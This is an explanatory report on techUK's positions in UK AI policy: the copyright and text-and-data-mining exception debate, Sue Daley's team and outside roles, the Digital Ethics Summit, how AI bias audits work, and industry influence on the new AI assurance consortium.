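techUK wants copyright law changed, and Walker has been its main voice on the issue. Developers train AI models on large numbers of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. UK law allows people to copy works for text and data mining (TDM) without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government began a consultation on changing this. One option was a commercial TDM exception with an opt-out, which would let companies copy works unless the owners had reserved their rights. Developers would also have to be more open about the works they used.

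The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had also questioned Holden, took evidence from Walker for its inquiry into the subject. According to techUK (2026), he told it that the UK had to consider its copyright law in a global context. He later complained that the committee had said explicitly that it did not want to hear about other countries' approaches.

In its report of 6 March 2026, the committee advised against a new TDM exception with an opt-out. It called for a legal requirement to disclose training data, and for action against unauthorised digital replicas made "in the style of" a creator's work. The committee had taken a similar position in its 2024 report on large language models. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the committee urged the government in that report to give rights holders the power to check whether anyone had used their work without permission,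 and to invest in large training datasets so that technology companies would use licensed material.

Creative workers' basic objection to a copyright exception is that it reverses the usual rule, under which anyone who wants to use a work commercially must ask first. An opt-out leaves each writer or photographer to reserve their rights, though copies of their work may already be on many sites they don't control. It also does little for people whose work has already been used to train a model, and the finished system may compete with them for commissions. In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of silent recordings in protest at the government's plan.

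techUK replied to the committee on 11 March. Its argument has several steps, and they are not equally strong.

It starts from the claim that the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU all have clearer rules on text and data mining. This is only partly convincing. Walker predicted that American courts would determine the legal framework for AI and copyright, so the American rules are not yet settled, even if they may be more favourable to developers. The EU's exception lets rights holders opt out of commercial mining, so it is close to the model that the committee advised against.

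techUK then argues that companies will train models where the rules are clearer and more predictable. Here its own earlier evidence is awkward. Ross told MPs in 2023 that regulation was "a small part of that calculation" when AI companies decided where to put their resources. Skills, infrastructure and access to markets mattered too, and large AI companies had been choosing the UK over other European countries. They did so although the EU already had its exception and the UK did not. Ross added later in the hearing that he did not mean to play regulation down. He was also talking about where companies put offices and staff, and a training run is easier to move than a research team. Even so, techUK has not shown that copyright law is what keeps training out of Britain.

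The next claim is that training AI models matters economically because it creates steady demand for computing power and data centres. techUK's members warned that without reform the UK could become mainly a "deployment market" for models from elsewhere. That would hurt companies that build data centres. But David argues that Britain's weakness is in using technology, and running AI for millions of users also takes data centres. Ross gave other reasons for slow building, namely shortages of power, sites and planning permission, which a copyright exception would not fix.

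techUK's strongest point is that a British restriction will not stop developers abroad from training on British works. If a model trained in California has already learned from a British novel, the novelist gains nothing from a rule that keeps the training out of Britain, and the country loses the jobs. It is a good argument against relying on copyright law alone. It does not work as well against the committee's transparency proposal, because Parliament could require disclosure from anyone selling a model in the UK, wherever they trained it. Writers and musicians could then at least find out what a company had used and decide whether to seek payment or sue.

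techUK says a market in licences could still develop under an exception. It agrees with the committee that this market should grow without depending on a single marketplace. But a developer has less reason to pay for something it can legally copy for nothing. With an effective opt-out, copyright owners could withhold their work and negotiate, though how well this works depends largely on whether opting out is easy and whether developers respect it. In its March reply, techUK asked for a TDM exception without saying whether it should include an opt-out.

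techUK also found a tension in the committee's own position. The peers wanted the UK to develop sovereign AI, meaning models under national control, while opposing a change that would make training data easier to get. Licensed datasets, which the committee had recommended in 2024, are one way out, though they would cost money and would probably be smaller than what American developers use.

Walker called the committee's recommendations a recipe for making the UK "an AI taker rather than an AI maker". The evidence doesn't support so stark a choice. A copyright exception might bring some training to Britain, particularly the fine-tuning of existing models by smaller companies, which needs much less computing power. It is much less likely to bring frontier training.

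The government has not introduced the copyright exception techUK wants. When techUK replied to the committee, it complained that ministers had repeatedly delayed a decision, and techUK's list of bills in the King's Speech two months later includes none on copyright. Commercial developers in the UK therefore still need permission to mine protected works, and owners still have no general legal right to find out which works a developer has used.

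## Sue Daley and the technology team on AI ethics and assurance

Walker's team deals mainly with legislation and what techUK wants from ministers. Sue Daley, the director of technology and innovation, runs techUK's work on the technologies themselves, including how companies use them and how customers can judge whether to trust them. She also comes from public affairs rather than engineering. She joined in January 2015 from the security software company Symantec, where she ran government relations in the UK and Ireland. Before that she was a senior policy adviser at the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents businesses of all kinds.

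Daley's remit covers AI, data, cloud computing, quantum computing, semiconductors, digital identity and digital ethics. The technology and policy teams are not strictly separated on AI. For example, techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for an event on AI assurance, lists both Daley and Kir Nuthi, who handles AI policy under Walker, as contacts.

### Daley's colleagues and the AI adoption programme

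Tess Buckley is the senior programme manager for AI assurance and digital ethics. She has a master's degree in AI and philosophy and used to analyse companies' digital responsibility for a dataset. According to techUK, investors paid for that work to understand the risks in their portfolios.

Rory Daniels, a former civil servant, heads a team of five on emerging technology, which covers AI innovation, robotics, quantum computing and chips. He chairs a committee of 36 senior people from member companies and sits on a government advisory group on robotics.

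Usman Ikhlaq joined in January 2024 after policy work in advertising, and runs the AI adoption programme, the practical side of David's campaign. Ikhlaq looks for what stops members from using AI at scale, and runs webinars, campaigns and an online AI Hub to help them.

In June 2026 techUK also agreed to work on a library of AI use cases with Katie Gallagher, the independent "AI champion" who wrote the adoption plan for the digital and technology sector. techUK thinks companies hear many warnings about AI but see few practical examples of it working. The library is a reasonable response, but it is starting in a sector that needs it less than most. According to techUK, 39% of digital and technology firms already use AI, against 25% of all firms. The library would also be more useful if it included failures, which companies are less keen to publicise.

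techUK has been careful about AI's effect on jobs. It joined the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, a £20 million government scheme to study what AI does to entry-level work, but noted that there was not yet causal evidence of an effect on entry-level hiring at scale.

### Daley's outside posts and her view of regulation

Daley sits on the Bank of England's AI Consortium, the closest of her outside roles to AI regulation. Its members, from finance and technology, discuss with the Bank how financial firms use AI and what risks it creates. The consortium advises but does not make rules. She also sits on the Smart Data Council, which deals with schemes that let customers pass their data securely from one company to another, as open banking does for bank accounts. An AI service that managed someone's household bills would need such data. Earlier, she served on the Independent Future of Compute Review,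 which urged the government in a 2023 report to invest in much more computing power, including for AI research.

Her techUK biography lists these posts but doesn't describe what she did in them. It also lists the government's Women in Tech Taskforce, an advisory group on satellite applications, and the Digital Strategic Advisory Group of BSI, the national standards body. She used to co-chair the National Data Strategy Forum.

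In *The UK's strategy for AI regulation and responsible development*, Daley (2024) welcomed the government's response to the White Paper consultation, including its reliance on sector regulators. She also welcomed £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI and £80 million for nine research hubs. She asked ministers to act quickly, work with other countries and promote international standards. She wrote that AI might need "additional layers of regulation and oversight" in future, but did not say which.

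Her assessment of the £10 million was generous. Split equally among all the UK's regulators, it would give each about £100,000, perhaps enough to employ one or two specialists for a year. The total was also less than the tens of millions that Holden had discussed with the Lords a few months earlier.

Daley was also on a panel about good AI governance at the DRCF's 2026 Responsible AI Forum (DRCF, 2026). The panel stressed using existing tools and identifying their gaps, which is close to what techUK has argued since 2023.

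### The Digital Ethics Summit

techUK held its first Digital Ethics Summit in December 2017, to bring together business, academia, government and charities. Daley, in *The fifth techUK Digital Ethics Summit*, recalls that techUK booked a room for 70 people and more than 300 registered. The organisers believed that careless use of AI could waste its benefits, and wanted to know what digital ethics would mean in practice and what institutions the UK needed. Part of the answer came at the event itself. The government discussed its new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, announced the creation of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

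Some later programmes were more speculative. techUK's *Event Invite* (2022) advertised discussions of ethics in the metaverse and AI "sentience" at a summit held a week after ChatGPT came out. The National Quantum Computing Centre's notice, *Digital Ethics Summit 2024* (2024), mentions a session on ethics beyond AI.

By 2025 the main subject was how to check AI systems already in use. techUK's *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (2025) records Walker's opening remarks, which described a shift "from ethics to assurance, safety to security, principles to compliance". He thought this shift made ethical foresight more important. A later panel concluded that the change from "safety" to "security" was mostly semantic.

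The move from ethics to assurance is a change of substance, because ethics includes the question of whether anyone should build a system at all, while assurance mostly establishes whether it works as its makers claim. A system could pass every test and still have an objectionable purpose. Daley's panel at the 2025 summit addressed this kind of ethical question when it advised against predictive AI in sensitive areas such as welfare and policing. The panel also warned against rushed legislation, although techUK's account does not attribute either view to a particular speaker.

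The tenth summit, on 2 December 2026, returned to the question of institutions. Its programme, techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026), acknowledged that some bodies had ended, possibly leaving gaps. It named none, but the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a likely example, because it lost its name and became a directorate within government.

The programme also included doubts about techUK's favoured remedies. Its questions included whether assurance is the answer to building trust in AI, and whether regulating frontier models would help the UK more than voluntary standards and testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute had a session on how to put things right after AI has harmed people, whereas the organisers in 2017 had mainly hoped to prevent harm through foresight. Walker was again listed to open the day. techUK published its account of the 2025 summit 16 days after the event, and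 that summit remains the latest with a written record of what its speakers said.

### How AI assurance works

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy, then communicating the result. *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, from BCS, the professional body for IT, compares it to a financial audit, in which an independent auditor checks a company's accounts.

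A hypothetical employer wants to buy software to shortlist job applicants, and the developer says it treats men and women fairly. An assessor first has to define fairness in measurable terms, for example that the software shortlists similar proportions of equally qualified men and women. The assessor then feeds in 1,000 applications from each group, matched for qualifications. If the software shortlists 400 of the men and 280 of the women, the rates are 40% and 28%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.7. Under American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. British law sets no such threshold, so somebody has to choose one.

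Next the assessor looks for the cause. If changing only the name on an application from James to Sarah lowers its score, the software is probably responding to gender directly. If the score stays the same, the software may be penalising something more common among women, such as a career break. The developer then changes the software, and the assessor repeats the tests because correcting the results for one group can make them worse for another. Any later update could make the findings out of date.

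This kind of test examines a system's inputs and outputs. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call it a technical audit. A compliance audit would instead check whether the employer had followed the right procedures, such as having a person review rejections.

How far anyone can rely on an assessment depends partly on who did it. A developer can test its own product or pay an outside firm to do so. Groves and colleagues reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess, though they note that the line is often unclear in practice. The government uses the term more loosely. Its plan to expand third-party assurance is largely about firms that sell their services to clients. These firms have a commercial reason not to upset their clients, a problem financial auditors have long had.

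### techUK's role in the assurance consortium

The government wants assurance to become an industry as well as a safeguard. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removed barriers to AI adoption.

The roadmap led to the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads it. The other core members are BSI, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) and two independent experts, one of them the computer scientist Wendy Hall. techUK leads the Industry Advisory Group but is not a core member.

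The consortium's first-year tasks include producing a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, a framework of the skills they need, and a list of the information they need from the companies they assess. It will also make recommendations on data standards and on how to build a recognised profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the code, the skills framework and the information list as building blocks for a certification scheme, which would probably start with AI auditors.

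techUK had worked on the subject before. In April 2025 it published a paper on people who do responsible AI work inside companies, which found unclear job definitions, no established career paths and no standard training. It also argues that demand for assurance is growing because investors, insurers and procurement teams have started to want evidence about AI systems. That would give companies a reason to pay for assurance without a law requiring it.

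In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, Daley said techUK's role was to keep the work "grounded in how industry operates today". She also said the market could grow six-fold over the next decade. The government forecast in the same announcement implies more than eighteen-fold growth. Daley may have been using an older estimate, but forecasts that differ this much are a poor basis for planning.

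By September, work on the code, the skills framework and the information list was under way. techUK acknowledged that the sector still lacked an agreed skills framework and a professional body to uphold standards.

### Who should write the standards

techUK's members build and buy the AI systems that assessors will examine, so there is an obvious objection to giving them a say in how assurance works. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) makes a similar objection to the EU's AI standards. The campaign group identified 143 people on the committee drafting them. Of these, 78 worked for companies or consultancies and only 13 for civil society organisations. The stakes are high because a company that follows the finished standards can presume that it complies with the AI Act. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at the group, called the arrangement "deeply problematic" in a report by Euronews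 (2025), since the standards deal with fairness and fundamental rights.

Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI evaluation, made the related point at techUK's 2025 summit that whoever defines an evaluation essentially defines success. In the recruitment example, this is the person who decides whether 0.8 is good enough.

The objection applies less to the British consortium. Its voluntary code will cover the conduct of assessors, not the design of AI products. No AI developer is a core member, and techUK's group only advises.

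It is stronger on access to information. An assessor cannot test the recruitment software without access to it, and may need its training data to find the cause of a bias. Developers have an interest in sharing as little as possible, sometimes for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or applicants' privacy. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes that without clear guidance firms may err towards withholding information. If the industry group pressed for a short list of what assessors can ask to see, the audits would be weaker however well the consortium trained the auditors.

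The usual reply is that standards need practitioners' knowledge. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's majority on the committee was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, and also concluded that practitioners' evidence was crucial to building the profession. Some interviewees complained that standards can constrain an assessment in practice.

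People who had never audited an AI system would probably write a code full of impossible or useless demands, so this argument is a good reason to listen to assessors. It is a weaker reason to let the companies they assess influence what the assessors can see. techUK represents both groups. Advai, for example, sells AI testing and sponsored the 2026 summit, where its chief executive was due to speak on a panel about trust.

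Public oversight would let industry contribute without giving it the final decision. For the most advanced models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. UKAS already accredits organisations that test and certify products, so it could do part of this job in Britain. But the consortium's first-year tasks do not include enforcement.

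The Ada Lovelace Institute has also called for stronger independent scrutiny. In May 2026 it warned that many approaches to AI governance still depended on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). As a core member of the consortium, the institute can now argue for that scrutiny from within. Daley's group could make its own position easier to defend by publishing its advice, particularly on what developers should have to disclose.
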